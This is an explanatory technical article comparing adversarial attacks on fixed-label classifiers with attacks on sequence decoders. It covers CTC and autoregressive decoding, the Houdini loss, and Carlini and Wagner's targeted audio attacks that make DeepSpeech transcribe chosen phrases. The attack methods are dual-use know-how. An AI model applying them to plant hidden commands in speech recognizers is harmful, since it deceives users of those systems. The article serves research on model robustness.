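# Adversarial attacks on sequence decoders compared with attacks on fixed-label classifiers

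## What an attack must achieve against a classifier and against a sequence decoder

An adversarial attack is a deliberate, usually small change to a machine-learning model's input that makes the model return a wrong output or one the attacker chose. Work on such attacks against deep neural networks started mostly with image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different data.

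Many models return text instead of a fixed label. A speech recognizer writes a transcript, a translation system writes a sentence, and a captioning system describes a picture, with the length of the text depending on the input. The sequence decoder is the part of such a model that turns the network's numerical scores into text. Making a recognizer write "open the front door" is different from making a classifier label a picture of a cat "dog", because the recognizer has far more possible outputs and uses a search procedure to turn scores into words.

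### The attacker's goal and the attacker's access

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes adversarial examples as inputs with "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". The definition has changed little since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input that results from a small, well-crafted change to a real one. If x is the original input and δ is the perturbation, the adversarial example is x + δ. Two common measures of the size of δ are its Euclidean length (the L2 norm) and the largest change to any single pixel or audio sample (the L∞ norm), though neither matches human perception exactly.

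An untargeted attack seeks any wrong output, while a targeted attack seeks a particular output, t, chosen beforehand by the attacker. Against a classifier, the untargeted attack is easier. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat it as a shortcut for running a targeted attack on every wrong label and keeping the closest result. Against a decoder, an untargeted attack can be so easy that success gains the attacker little, because a transcript counts as wrong if one letter differs. The Gradient's *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks* gives the example of "I'm taking a walk" turning into "I am taking a walk". Most of the interest in speech is therefore in targeted attacks, or in untargeted ones that wreck the whole transcript.

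An attack also depends on what the attacker can see. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which measure how each score would respond to a tiny change in each part of the input. The procedure is then much like ordinary training, except that the algorithm adjusts the data while the model stays fixed.

An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides black-box attacks by what the model returns. Score-based attacks use the model's confidence values, from which an attacker can estimate gradients by trying different inputs. Decision-based attacks use only the final answer. For a decoder, that answer is a finished text, which may stay the same through many small changes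 to the input. An attacker may also build the adversarial example on a different model that they have full access to and hope that it also works on the target, which is usually called transfer.

### A classifier: one number decides

A fixed-label classifier computes one score per label (the scores are also known as logits) and returns the label with the highest score. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, so that they can pass for probabilities, but it leaves their order alone. The attacker who wants label t therefore needs its score z_t to beat all the others. One quantity, the margin loss, captures this:

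$$f(x+\delta) = \max_{j \neq t} z_j - z_t$$

The first term is the highest score among the labels the attacker does not want, so f is negative exactly when t outscores every other label and the classifier returns t. At zero there is a tie. Suppose the scores are 2.1 for "cat", 1.4 for "dog" and 0.3 for "frog", and the attacker wants "dog". Then f is 0.7, and the attack has to bring it below zero. The score for "frog" does not matter as long as it stays below the score for "dog".

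The condition "the classifier returns t" is either true or false, so it gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The attacker therefore optimizes a surrogate loss f, a differentiable quantity that stands in for the outcome. Carlini and Wagner minimize the size of δ plus a constant c times the surrogate, and look for the smallest c that still produces the target label. They also cut the margin off at a floor of −κ, so that once t leads by κ, increasing its lead does not lower the surrogate further. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that when κ is zero, the result sits right at the boundary, and a slight further change may undo it.

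The choice of surrogate matters even here, where the true condition is simple. Carlini and Wagner compared seven surrogates on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. One of them falls to zero as soon as the target's probability reaches one half. That probability is enough, since the other nine labels then share at most one half, but it is more than the attack needs, because t could be the most likely of ten labels with a probability of 0.2. In one comparison on randomly chosen target labels, that surrogate found an adversarial example in 55% of cases and the margin loss in 100%. Carlini and Wagner attribute the failures to the shape of the function rather than the threshold. Its gradient near the original image is so small that c must be very large to get the search moving, and the search then gives too little weight to keeping δ small.

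### CTC: many alignments, one text

Many speech recognizers score individual symbols rather than whole sentences. Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked one such network, DeepSpeech, in *Audio Adversarial Examples*. DeepSpeech divides audio into 50 frames per second and, for each frame, assigns a probability to every letter, the space, and a special "blank" symbol. The training data contain the spoken sentence but don't record which frames belong to which letter. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) is the standard method for training without that record.

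An alignment assigns one character or blank to every frame. CTC converts an alignment to text by merging neighbouring repeats and then dropping the blanks. With the blank written as a dash, the alignment "a a b – – b" reduces to "abb", because the blanks keep the two b's from merging. Several alignments usually reduce to the same text, because a speaker can hold a sound for more or fewer frames.

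The probability of one alignment π is the product of its per-frame probabilities, and the probability of a text p is the sum over all alignments that reduce to it:

$$\Pr(p \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \to p} \; \prod_i y^i_{\pi_i}$$

Here $y^i_{\pi_i}$ is the probability the network assigns at frame i to the symbol π has there. The CTC loss is −log Pr(p | x). The number of alignments grows very quickly with the length of the audio, but dynamic programming computes the sum over them efficiently. Training lowers this loss for the correct transcript, and an attacker with access to gradients can use the same method to lower it for a false one. The first successful attack on DeepSpeech begins this way.

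Reading a text off the frames is harder than computing the loss for a given text. Exact decoding would return the text with the highest total probability, but *Reinterpreting CTC training as iterative fitting* (2019) calls it impractical because the computation required grows exponentially. Greedy decoding takes the highest-scoring symbol at every frame and reduces the result. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial outputs, extends them at each step, discards the weakest, and returns the best complete output. The beam is needed because the number of possible beginnings also grows exponentially with input length, as *Back from the future* (2021) explains.

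### Two frames in which the decoder and the loss disagree

FRDCSA's *CTCDecoder*, the documentation of a small decoding program, gives an example of what can go wrong. In each of two frames, the network assigns a probability of 0.4 to "a" and 0.6 to the blank.

| Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Probability | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| blank | blank | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | (empty) |
| a | blank | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | a |
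| blank | a | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | a |
| a | a | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | a |

Greedy decoding picks the blank twice and returns the empty text, which has probability 0.36. But three alignments reduce to "a", with a total probability of 0.64, so an exact decoder would return "a".

If the attacker's target is "a", its CTC loss is −log 0.64, or about 0.45 in natural logarithms, well below the 1.02 for the empty text. The attacker is optimizing this loss, but the greedy decoder still outputs the empty text. If the attacker raises the probability of "a" to 0.49 in both frames, the total probability of the text "a" rises to about 0.74 and its loss falls to 0.30, but the greedy output is still empty. At 0.51, the output changes to "a". The loss falls smoothly throughout, so it doesn't show where the output will change.

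Greedy decoding can return a less probable text outside toy examples too. *Single-stage intake gesture detection using CTC loss and extended prefix beam search* (2020) has a case with two symbols, E and D, in which it returns "E D" although "E E D" is more probable. The paper's remedy is prefix beam search, which keeps partial texts instead of partial alignments and adds up the probabilities of the alignments behind each one. For every partial text it stores two probabilities, one for alignments that end in a blank and one for the rest, because a repeated letter counts as a new letter after a blank and otherwise merges with the previous one.

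Prefix beam search at width 1 is not always equivalent to greedy decoding, although the same paper equates them and they agree in the two-frame example. Suppose the first frame is "a" with certainty and the second is "b" with probability 0.4, "a" with 0.3 and blank with 0.3. Greedy decoding outputs "ab". Prefix beam search outputs "a", because it adds the probabilities of the two alignments that produce "a" and gets 0.6, against 0.4 for "ab". *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition* (2025) also defines greedy search as beam search of size 1, but for CTC it scores single alignments rather than sums, which gives the usual greedy rule and makes the equivalence correct. An attacker has to know which procedure the victim uses, since they can produce different texts from the same scores.

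Under exact decoding, a CTC loss below log 2 (about 0.69) guarantees that the decoder outputs the target. A loss that low means the target has a probability above one half. Every alignment reduces to exactly one text, so the probabilities of all texts add up to one, and no other text can be as probable. Carlini and Wagner state a stricter version, that a loss of zero is sufficient for success but not necessary. The loss can be far above zero when an attack succeeds, because a long transcript can be the most probable one with a tiny share of the total if the rest is spread thinly over many other texts.

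The guarantee holds only for the exact decoder, which few people use. The loss of 0.45 in the two-frame example is already below log 2.

### Decoders that write one token at a time

An autoregressive decoder works differently. It writes one token (a word or a piece of a word), feeds that token back in, and computes a fresh set of probabilities for the next. The probability of a text with tokens w₁ to wₙ is a product of conditional probabilities:

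$$\Pr(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid x) = \Pr(\text{end} \mid x, w_1,\dots,w_n)\,\prod_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(w_i \mid x, w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

The extra factor is for the end token, the symbol that ends the output, which matters to an attacker as well. If the target is "call home" and the decoder produces "call home tomorrow", the attack fails under exact-match scoring even though every target word is in place.

Greedy decoding here means taking the most probable token at each step, and it can miss the most probable text, as it can with CTC. For example, suppose the first token is "the" with probability 0.6 or "a" with probability 0.4. After "the" there are two equally likely continuations, and after "a" there is only one. Greedy decoding chooses "the" and produces a text with probability 0.30, whereas beam search with a width of two would find the text that begins with "a", which has probability 0.40.

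The one-half rule, however, is stronger for this kind of decoder. A product of numbers no larger than one can exceed one half only if every factor does. So when the whole target has a probability above one half, each of its tokens also has a probability above one half at its own step, and greedy decoding outputs the target. Beam search does too, as long as it ranks texts by the network's probabilities alone. None of these guarantees holds for systems that add a separate language model or a correction for length. CTC has no equivalent guarantee for greedy decoding, because it computes a text's probability by summing over alignments, and the greedy decoder uses only one of them.

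When the target sequence's probability is below one half, the loss is a poor guide to whether either kind of decoder will output it. Suppose the target has 20 tokens plus the end token, each with a conditional probability of 0.9. The product is about 0.11 and the loss about 2.2, yet greedy decoding outputs the target exactly. Suppose another perturbation makes 20 of the 21 factors nearly 1 and the remaining one 0.4, with a rival token at 0.6. The loss is much lower, about 0.9, but the greedy output is wrong. This happens because the loss sums over all the steps, while success under greedy decoding depends only on the worst one. At each step, the target token must beat every other token, given the target's earlier tokens, which is the same margin condition as for a classifier.

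### How wrong is a text?

A classifier's label is either right or wrong, but a decoder's output can be nearly right, so speech researchers usually measure its errors with the word error rate (WER). The WER is the number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to turn the reference text into the output, divided by the number of words in the reference. If the reference is "turn on the lights" and the output is "turn off the light", two of four words differ and the WER is 50%. The character error rate (CER) is the same measure applied to characters. In this example, changing "on" to "off" takes two edits and removing the "s" takes one, so the CER is three edits over 18 characters (including spaces), or about 17%. Insertions can push either rate past 100%. For example, the output "do not stop now" adds three words to the one-word reference "stop", which gives a WER of 300%.

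An attacker wants a high error rate when the reference is the correct transcript and a low one when the reference is the attacker's target. Some papers count a targeted attack as successful only if the output matches the target exactly, while others give partial credit, so their success percentages do not measure the same thing.

### Counting the targets

CIFAR-10, a common set of small images, has 10 labels, and ImageNet has 1,000. For text, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, count 170,000 English words, which gives 170,000⁵, or roughly 10²⁶, sequences of five words. DeepSpeech divides one second of audio into 50 frames and uses 27 characters besides the blank. For that second, CTC could in principle output about 6 × 10⁷⁰ different 50-character strings without doubled characters, though nearly all of them would be gibberish.

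Researchers cannot test every sentence that an attacker might want a speech recognizer to output. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner attacked every wrong label for each image, so they could report the easiest, average and hardest cases. ImageNet has too many labels for that, so they sampled 100. A success rate against a speech recognizer always rests on a few sentences that the researchers picked, so the hardest case cannot be measured.

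The size of the output space is a poor guide to how hard an attack is, because the number of possible outputs grows much faster than the number of conditions the attacker has to meet. Against a greedy autoregressive decoder whose tokens are whole words, a five-word target imposes six margins, one per word and one for the end token. A ten-word target imposes eleven, while the number of possible texts rises from about 10²⁶ to 10⁵². The longer target could still be harder because one δ has to satisfy all eleven margins at once. How badly they conflict depends on how many input values the attacker can adjust, and a second of audio at DeepSpeech's sampling rate has 16,000.

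Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack reached randomly chosen labels in every case on both CIFAR-10, which has 10 labels, and ImageNet, which has 1,000. The success rate of the fast gradient sign method, a weaker single-step attack, fell from 51% on CIFAR-10 to 2% on ImageNet. This drop may not be due to the number of labels, because the networks and image sizes also differed, and Carlini and Wagner warn against comparing results across models. Within ImageNet, where the network stays the same, the attacker's choice of label matters a good deal. The average L2 perturbation was 0.32 for any wrong label, 0.96 for a random one and 2.22 for the one the network considered least likely.

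Olivier and colleagues ran a cleaner test on CIFAR-10, varying the number of targets while keeping the perturbation limit fixed, a control that the ImageNet comparison lacks. Instead of asking only for a chosen label in first place, they asked for a chosen ordering of the top k labels, which at k = 3 gives 720 possible targets instead of 10. As k grew, the white-box success rate stayed above 95%, but the success rate of the same images on another model fell from above 30% to near 10%. Still, ten labels have only about 3.6 million orderings, far fewer than the number of five-word sentences.

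## Early attacks on recurrent networks and the Houdini loss

When Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues wrote *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), they knew of no earlier attack on a neural network that wasn't a classifier. They studied recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time and can output either a label or a sequence, and tested their attacks on one network of each kind.

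### Gradients through a loop

A recurrent network keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarizes the input so far. At each step it applies the same function φ to the old state and the next piece of input to compute a new state, hₜ = φ(hₜ₋₁, xₜ). Because the state feeds back into φ, a diagram of the computation contains a loop. An attacker computes gradients with the chain rule, which applies only to computations without loops.

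The solution is to unroll the network by writing out a separate copy of φ for each step. With three steps of input, the loop becomes a chain in which h₁ feeds h₂ and h₂ feeds h₃. The effect of the first input on the third output is then a product of ordinary derivatives:

$$\frac{\partial y_3}{\partial x_1} = \frac{\partial y_3}{\partial h_3}\cdot\frac{\partial h_3}{\partial h_2}\cdot\frac{\partial h_2}{\partial h_1}\cdot\frac{\partial h_1}{\partial x_1}$$

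Papernot and colleagues compute the derivative of each output step j with respect to each input step i and collect the results in a matrix, the Jacobian. Its entry J[i, j] measures how strongly, and in which direction, output step j responds to a small change at input step i. The attacker needs white-box access, as in the image attacks.

### A classifier of film reviews

The first network labels film reviews as positive or negative. It represents each word by 128 numbers (an embedding), and the Jacobian gives the direction to change those numbers to make the current label less likely. The attacker can't change them freely, because only about 10,000 combinations correspond to words in the network's dictionary. The algorithm therefore picks a word in the review and replaces it with the dictionary word that changes the numbers most nearly in this direction, comparing only whether each number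 goes up or down. It repeats this with other words until the label flips.

The reviews averaged 71.06 words, and flipping the label took 9.18 replacements on average, or about 13% of the words. Changing "I" to "Excellent" was enough to flip the label of "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night".

The algorithm caused the network to mislabel all 2,000 reviews, but it has no limit on the number of words it can replace, so the 100% success rate is less informative than the average of 9.18 replacements per review. The reviews also came from the training set, which the network had classified without error. It classified only 78.21% of the 500 test reviews correctly, so it had probably memorized some of its training data, and the number of replacements might be different for new reviews. A human reader would notice many of these changes, and Papernot and colleagues left preserving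 grammar and meaning to future work.

This experiment is difficult only because the input consists of words. The output is simple because there are two labels, so making one less likely makes the other more likely.

### Sequence output without a decoder

For the network with sequence output, Papernot and colleagues replaced the condition "the label changes" with a condition on distance. The attacker looks for the smallest change z that brings the output close enough to a desired sequence y*:

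$$\min \|z\| \quad \text{such that} \quad \|f(x+z) - y^*\| < \Delta$$

Here Δ is the error the attacker will tolerate. To change one output step without changing the others, the attacker looks for parts of the input with a large Jacobian entry for that step and small entries for the rest.

They tried this on a small network trained on 100 synthetic pairs of sequences. Every sequence had ten steps, with five numbers per input step and three per output step. The numbers were random, except that each output step depended strongly on the input one or two steps earlier. In the published example, the attack altered one value at output step 5 and another at step 8, mainly by changing one input value at step 4 and one at step 6. These delays of one and two steps match those built into the data.

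Papernot and colleagues report no success rate for this attack. The example shows that gradients can steer a chosen part of an output sequence, but the task lacks most of what distinguishes a sequence decoder from a classifier. The output always has ten steps and consists of the network's raw numbers, with no decoding step to turn them into text. Each output step depends on only a small part of the input, so changing one step barely disturbs the others. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) describes both experiments, but its summary table lists the work only under text classification.

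### Why word error rate has no useful gradient

In *Houdini*, Cisse, Adi and colleagues (2017) attacked a speech recognizer, so they had to deal with decoded text. They argued that an attack should maximize the task loss, the measure used to judge the system, which for speech is usually the word error rate (WER).

A tiny change to the audio usually leaves the decoded text and its word error rate (WER) unchanged. When a word does change, the WER jumps. The WER's gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so the attacker needs a differentiable surrogate loss.

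A surrogate loss is consistent if, given enough data, optimizing it also optimizes the task loss. The usual surrogates for classification accuracy have this theoretical guarantee. Cisse and colleagues knew of no such guarantee for the CTC loss and the WER, and wrote that one can at best expect a strong correlation between the two.

The CTC loss depends only on the probability of one text. *Smart Library* (2016), which used CTC to read the text on library books, points out that CTC training treats all incorrect outputs as equally bad. Suppose the correct transcript is "turn on the lights" and two different perturbations each lower its probability to 0.3. The CTC loss is 1.20 in both cases, but the WER is 25% if the decoder outputs "turn on the light" and 75% if it outputs "burn on a flight".

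Speech researchers had already faced this problem in training. *Towards End-To-End Speech Recognition with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2014) trained a recognizer to minimize the expected error, the average error over possible transcripts weighted by their probabilities. Each transcript's error is fixed, but the probabilities change smoothly, so the average has a gradient. *Minimum Word Error Rate Training for Attention-based Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Prabhavalkar, 2017) approximated this average with a short list of the recognizer's best guesses and improved performance by up to 8.2% relative to the baseline. *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) reports that such models gain less from this method than older hybrid systems do, possibly because their ordinary training already scores whole sequences.

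These gains are modest, but the gap between the two losses could matter more to an untargeted attacker. In training, the CTC loss and the WER are both lowest at the correct transcript. An untargeted attacker moves away from that transcript, towards many wrong ones that the CTC loss doesn't distinguish.

### The Houdini loss

Cisse and colleagues' surrogate multiplies a probability by the task loss:

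$$\ell_H = \Pr_{\gamma \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)}\big[\,g(x,y) - g(x,\hat{y}) < \gamma\,\big]\cdot \ell(\hat{y}, y)$$

The network's score for the correct text y is g(x, y), and its score for the text ŷ that the decoder outputs is g(x, ŷ). A CTC network computes a text's score from the sum over its alignments. The task loss ℓ(ŷ, y) is the WER of the output, and γ is noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

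The probability rises with the wrong text's lead, from 0.5 when the two scores are equal to 0.84 at a lead of 1 and 0.98 at a lead of 2. Without the noise, the comparison would be a yes-or-no condition with no gradient to follow. The probability is then multiplied by the task loss, which measures how bad the wrong text is. If the wrong text has a WER of 50% and leads by 1, the Houdini loss is 0.84 × 0.5 = 0.42.

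Since a probability can't exceed one, the Houdini loss can't exceed the task loss, and it approaches the task loss as the lead grows. An attacker who gets it above 0.4 therefore knows that the WER is above 40%. If m is the score difference inside the brackets, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x \ell_H = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-m^2/2}\;\ell(\hat{y},y)\,\big(\nabla_x g(x,\hat{y}) - \nabla_x g(x,y)\big)$$

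Following it raises the score of the wrong text and lowers that of the correct one.

An older surrogate, the probit loss, adds noise to the network's parameters and averages the task loss over many noisy copies of the network. It is consistent, but it needs hundreds or thousands of decodings per step to give a stable gradient, while Houdini needs one. Cisse and colleagues compared the two on speech, using 20 noisy copies for the probit loss. The probit attack raised the CER to 5.97%, compared with 4.50% for Houdini, but listeners could always tell its audio from the original.

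Houdini's gradient is zero at the start of an untargeted attack if the recognizer transcribes the recording correctly, because ŷ then equals y and the task loss is zero. The attacker therefore has to replace ŷ with some other text. In their speech experiment, Cisse and colleagues used "Forty Two" for every recording.

This choice makes the results harder to interpret. The task loss is now the WER of "Forty Two" against the correct transcript, which stays the same however the audio changes, so it only rescales the gradient. An attack that uses just the gradient's sign, such as the fast gradient sign method, ignores that scale. The guarantee about the WER also no longer holds, because "Forty Two" is not the decoder's output. If Houdini beats the CTC loss in this experiment, the more likely reason is that its gradient uses the scores of two texts instead of the single score used by the CTC loss.

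### Results on speech

The recognizer was a CTC network modelled on DeepSpeech 2, with no separate language model. The test data were 2,620 segments from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Before the attack, the network had a WER of 12% and a CER of 1.5% on these segments. The limit ε is the largest change allowed to any single input value.

| ε | WER, CTC attack | WER, Houdini attack | CER, CTC attack | CER, Houdini attack |
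|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20% | 46.5% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| 0.1 | 29.8% | 66.5% | 4% | 6.5% |
| 0.2 | 51% | 85.4% | 6.9% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 68% | 96.1% | 9.3% | 12% |

At the smallest distortion, Houdini's WER is 2.3 times that of the CTC attack. This ratio understates the difference, because 12 points of each figure are errors the network made without any attack. The CTC attack added 8 points and Houdini added 34.5, more than four times as many. At the largest distortion, Houdini added only 1.5 times as many points as the CTC attack.

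The CER figures look too low given the WER figures. At about five characters per word, a CER of 12% is less than one edit per word, which is hard to reconcile with a WER of 96.1% unless many of the edits added or removed spaces. The comparison between the two attacks is probably more reliable than the absolute numbers.

Houdini's advantage was less consistent on images. Cisse and colleagues also attacked a pose estimator, which locates a person's joints, and a segmentation model, which assigns a class to every pixel. After 100 steps against the pose estimator, Houdini cut the share of correctly located joints from 89.4% to 0.57%, while the training loss cut it to 24.12%. In untargeted attacks on segmentation, Houdini needed about 30% less distortion than the training loss to halve the score. In targeted attacks run to completion, the two losses needed almost the same distortion. In the published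 NIPS 2017 reviews, one reviewer found the benefit clear for speech but not very large for the image tasks.

### Could listeners hear the difference?

Cisse and colleagues tested 100 adversarial recordings on about 100 listeners, with at least nine people judging each recording. Listeners heard two clips, the original and the adversarial version, and then had to say which of the two a third clip matched. They were right 53.73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Cisse and colleagues conclude that the difference is not statistically significant.

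That conclusion is doubtful. A hundred recordings with nine judgements each make at least 900 judgements, and if these were independent, guessing would give a result this far from 50% only about 2.5% of the time. Judgements by the same listener are not fully independent, which weakens the calculation, and the effect is small. The comparison with the probit loss gives the same 53.73% for ε = 0.05, so the test seems to cover only the smallest distortion. It is therefore not evidence that the attack with a WER of 96.1% was inaudible.

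The recognizer's input was a spectrogram, which records the energy at each frequency over time, so an altered spectrogram had to be converted back to sound before anyone could hear it. A NIPS reviewer heard buzzing in the submitted audio files and suspected a poor conversion. If the unaltered clips went through the same conversion, listeners would have heard buzzing in both versions, and the buzzing could have masked the perturbation.

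### The trial on Google Voice

The same recordings also worked to some extent on Google Voice, which Cisse and colleagues could not inspect. They played original and adversarial clips to an Android phone running Google Voice and saw only the final transcripts. The attack was untargeted, and it relied on transfer because they had generated the adversarial clips with their own network.

"Houdini: Fooling Deep Structured Prediction Models" gives two examples. Google Voice transcribed the original recordings with a few mistakes and the adversarial versions very badly. "Graceful and animated" became "grateful then admitted", and "silver candlesticks" became "filter count six". Two examples without an error rate can't show how often this happens. The paper also doesn't compare the attack with random noise of the same loudness, so some of the damage may have come from playing a degraded recording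 across a room. Later work took up the stricter test of transferring a sentence chosen by the attacker.

### Chosen transcripts

Cisse and colleagues also tried targeted attacks by applying the method repeatedly, starting each step from the previous adversarial recording. The recognizer's output moved towards the target when the target sounded similar to the original. A target that sounded very different still caused mistakes, but the output did not necessarily resemble it.

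Neither of the two published examples reaches its target, so both attacks fail under exact-match scoring. For a recording of "a great saint saint Francis Xavier", the target was "a green thank saint frenzier" and the recognizer output "a green thanked saint fredstus savia", a word error rate (WER) of 60% against the target. In the other example, the target was "notty am right to leave you soggy happiness", and the output has a WER of 125% against it, worse than the 100% an empty transcript would score.

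The targeted attacks on images had worked much better. Cisse and colleagues made the pose estimator place a standing person's joints in a horizontal pose and the segmentation model find a cartoon minion in an image that didn't contain one. They concluded that targeted attacks "seem to be much more challenging" for speech than for these visual systems.

The number of possible outputs can't explain this difference. Even with only two classes, a 10-by-10-pixel patch has more possible segmentations than there are five-word sentences. But a segmentation model returns exactly one class for each pixel, so the attacker knows which output has to change at which pixel. In speech recognition, the target text can be spread over the audio frames in many ways.

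Cisse and colleagues published this judgement in a July 2017 preprint. In January 2018, Carlini and Wagner quoted it and then refuted it by showing that, with white-box access, they could make DeepSpeech output any phrase they chose. Their attack used the ordinary CTC loss as a starting point.

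## DeepSpeech with full access to the model

Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's implementation of DeepSpeech with white-box access. They kept the outline of their 2016 attack on image classifiers but had to change several parts to handle the decoder and the audio input.

### Why the classifier's condition no longer works

The attacker wants the quietest perturbation that produces the chosen text:

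$$\min_\delta\; dB_x(\delta)\quad\text{such that}\quad C(x+\delta)=t,\quad x+\delta\in[-M,M]$$

C is the whole recognizer, including its decoder, and t is the target text. M is 2¹⁵, the limit of a 16-bit audio sample, so the last condition keeps the result within the range an audio file can store. dB_x(δ) is the peak level (the loudest sample) of the perturbation relative to that of the recording, in decibels. It is negative when the perturbation is quieter, and each drop of 20 dB is a tenfold reduction. At −31 dB, for example, the perturbation's peak is about 2.8% of the recording's.

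As with a classifier, gradient descent needs a surrogate for the true-or-false condition C(x + δ) = t. The margin loss is not available because DeepSpeech scores individual symbols rather than whole texts. An equivalent loss would compare the probabilities of the target text and the most probable alternative, and finding that alternative is about as hard as exact decoding.

Carlini and Wagner therefore used the CTC loss of the target text as the surrogate. An attack can succeed long before this loss reaches zero. In the one example they plotted, the recognizer output the target only once the loss was below 10, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Because the loss doesn't show when the attack has succeeded, the search may keep adding distortion to lower a loss that is already low enough, making the attack louder than necessary.

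### From the loss back to the waveform

Before audio reaches DeepSpeech's network, a preprocessing step called the mel-frequency cepstrum (MFC) converts each frame of the waveform into a short list of numbers that describe its frequency content. Cisse and colleagues had altered a spectrogram, which they then had to convert back to sound. Carlini and Wagner avoided that conversion by using the chain rule to compute the gradient of the loss through both the network and the MFC, back to each audio sample. Their attack therefore changes the values in the audio file directly.

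The attack also adjusts the whole recording at once, whereas earlier researchers built "hidden voice commands" one frame at a time. These commands sound like noise to a listener, but a recognizer transcribes them as speech.

The optimizer works with fractional values, but the audio file stores whole numbers, so rounding could undo the attack. According to the slides of a talk by Carlini and Wagner, they had to add random noise during the search to prevent this.

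### Lowering the limit step by step

The decibel measure depends only on the single loudest sample of the perturbation. When the optimizer reduces that sample, another becomes the loudest, and the search tends to oscillate without settling. Carlini and Wagner therefore minimized the total energy of the perturbation and used the decibel measure only as a limit, τ:

$$\min_\delta\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot \text{CTC-Loss}(x+\delta,\,t)\quad\text{such that}\quad dB_x(\delta)\le\tau$$

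The search starts with a generous limit, τ. Each time it finds a perturbation that works, it lowers τ and continues from there, until it can't find another. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which re-tested published defences, describes the default code as lowering the limit by 10% (a little under 1 dB) after each success.

Carlini and Wagner allowed up to 5,000 steps of Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. Generating one adversarial recording took about an hour on a single graphics card, and generating ten at once cut this to a few minutes each.

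They tested the attack on the first 100 test clips of Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recorded sentences, and chose ten incorrect transcripts at random for each clip. They excluded targets that the recognizer could not output for that clip, such as a text with more characters than the clip has frames. An attack counted as successful only if the output matched the target exactly.

All the attacks succeeded, with a mean distortion of −31 dB, which Carlini and Wagner compare to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. The distortion is more informative than the 100% success rate, because the search starts from a generous distortion limit. As *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* points out, an attack with unlimited distortion should always succeed eventually. The distortion varied widely, with a 95% interval from −45 dB, where the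 perturbation's peak is about 0.6% of the recording's, to −15 dB, where it is about 18%.

### Fixing the alignment

Minimizing the CTC loss also wastes part of the perturbation on letters that are already right. Suppose the target is "abcd" and the recognizer outputs "abcx". Only the last letter has to change, but making the network more certain of the "a" lowers the loss too.

To avoid this, Carlini and Wagner added a second attack that starts from the result of the first. They take the adversarial recording found with the CTC loss and note the highest-scoring symbol at each frame. These symbols form an alignment π, which they keep fixed from then on. The text is now a list of frames with one required symbol each, and each frame can have its own margin loss, as a classifier would:

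$$\ell_i=\max\Big(\max_{s\ne\pi_i} y^i_s-y^i_{\pi_i},\;0\Big)$$

Here $y^i_s$ is the network's score for symbol s at frame i. The loss is zero once the required symbol has the highest score, and raising that score further does not reduce the loss.

The paper prints this formula with the sign reversed, which makes the loss positive when the required symbol leads and zero when it trails. Minimizing that version would lower a leading symbol until it no longer led. The version above matches the paper's verbal description.

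Each frame also has its own weight in the new problem:

$$\min_\delta\; \|\delta\|_2^2+\sum_i c_i\,\ell_i(x+\delta,\pi_i)\quad\text{such that}\quad dB_x(\delta)<\tau$$

Some characters are harder to produce than others. A single weight c has to be high enough for the hardest character, which makes it too high for the rest. With a separate weight for each character, the attack can use high values only for the characters that require them.

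A four-second clip has 200 frames, so the attacker now has to solve 200 classification problems, each with 28 symbols, using a single perturbation of 64,000 samples. Requiring one particular alignment is stricter than necessary, because any alignment that reduces to the target would do. Trying them all would take too long, so Carlini and Wagner use the one the CTC attack produced, though a different alignment might allow a quieter attack.

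The mean distortion fell from −31 dB to −38 dB, which cut the perturbation's peak by more than half. The choice of loss had mattered more for images, where it could change the distortion by a factor of three or more.

### The attack depends on the decoder

However, this improved fixed-alignment attack is guaranteed to work only against a greedy decoder. Carlini and Wagner found that a beam-search decoder's output was often closer to the target than to the original sentence but didn't match the target exactly.

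The two-frame example from the first section shows how this can happen. The blank is already the most likely symbol in both frames, so if the attacker's target is the empty text, both margin losses are zero and the attack looks finished. A greedy decoder returns the empty text, but a decoder that adds up the probabilities of alignments returns "a". The margin losses only ensure that the chosen alignment is more likely than every other single alignment.

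The two distortion figures therefore come from slightly different tasks. Some of the 7 dB may come from the better loss and some from having to fool only a greedy decoder, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Classifiers don't have this problem, because their scores determine the label without a choice of decoder. An attacker who knows a CTC recognizer's network parameters but not its decoder would be safer using the CTC loss, even though it produces a louder perturbation.

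### Fast speech, music and silence

DeepSpeech outputs at most one character per frame, or 50 characters per second. Carlini and Wagner also tried targets at this maximum rate. The attack is simpler for these targets because they have only one possible alignment, with one character in every frame, so the margin loss can be used from the start. The attack succeeded with a mean distortion of −18 dB. In an example from their talk, DeepSpeech transcribes the original recording as a ten-word sentence about people staring at a table, and the adversarial version as the first 36 words of *A Tale of Two Cities*.

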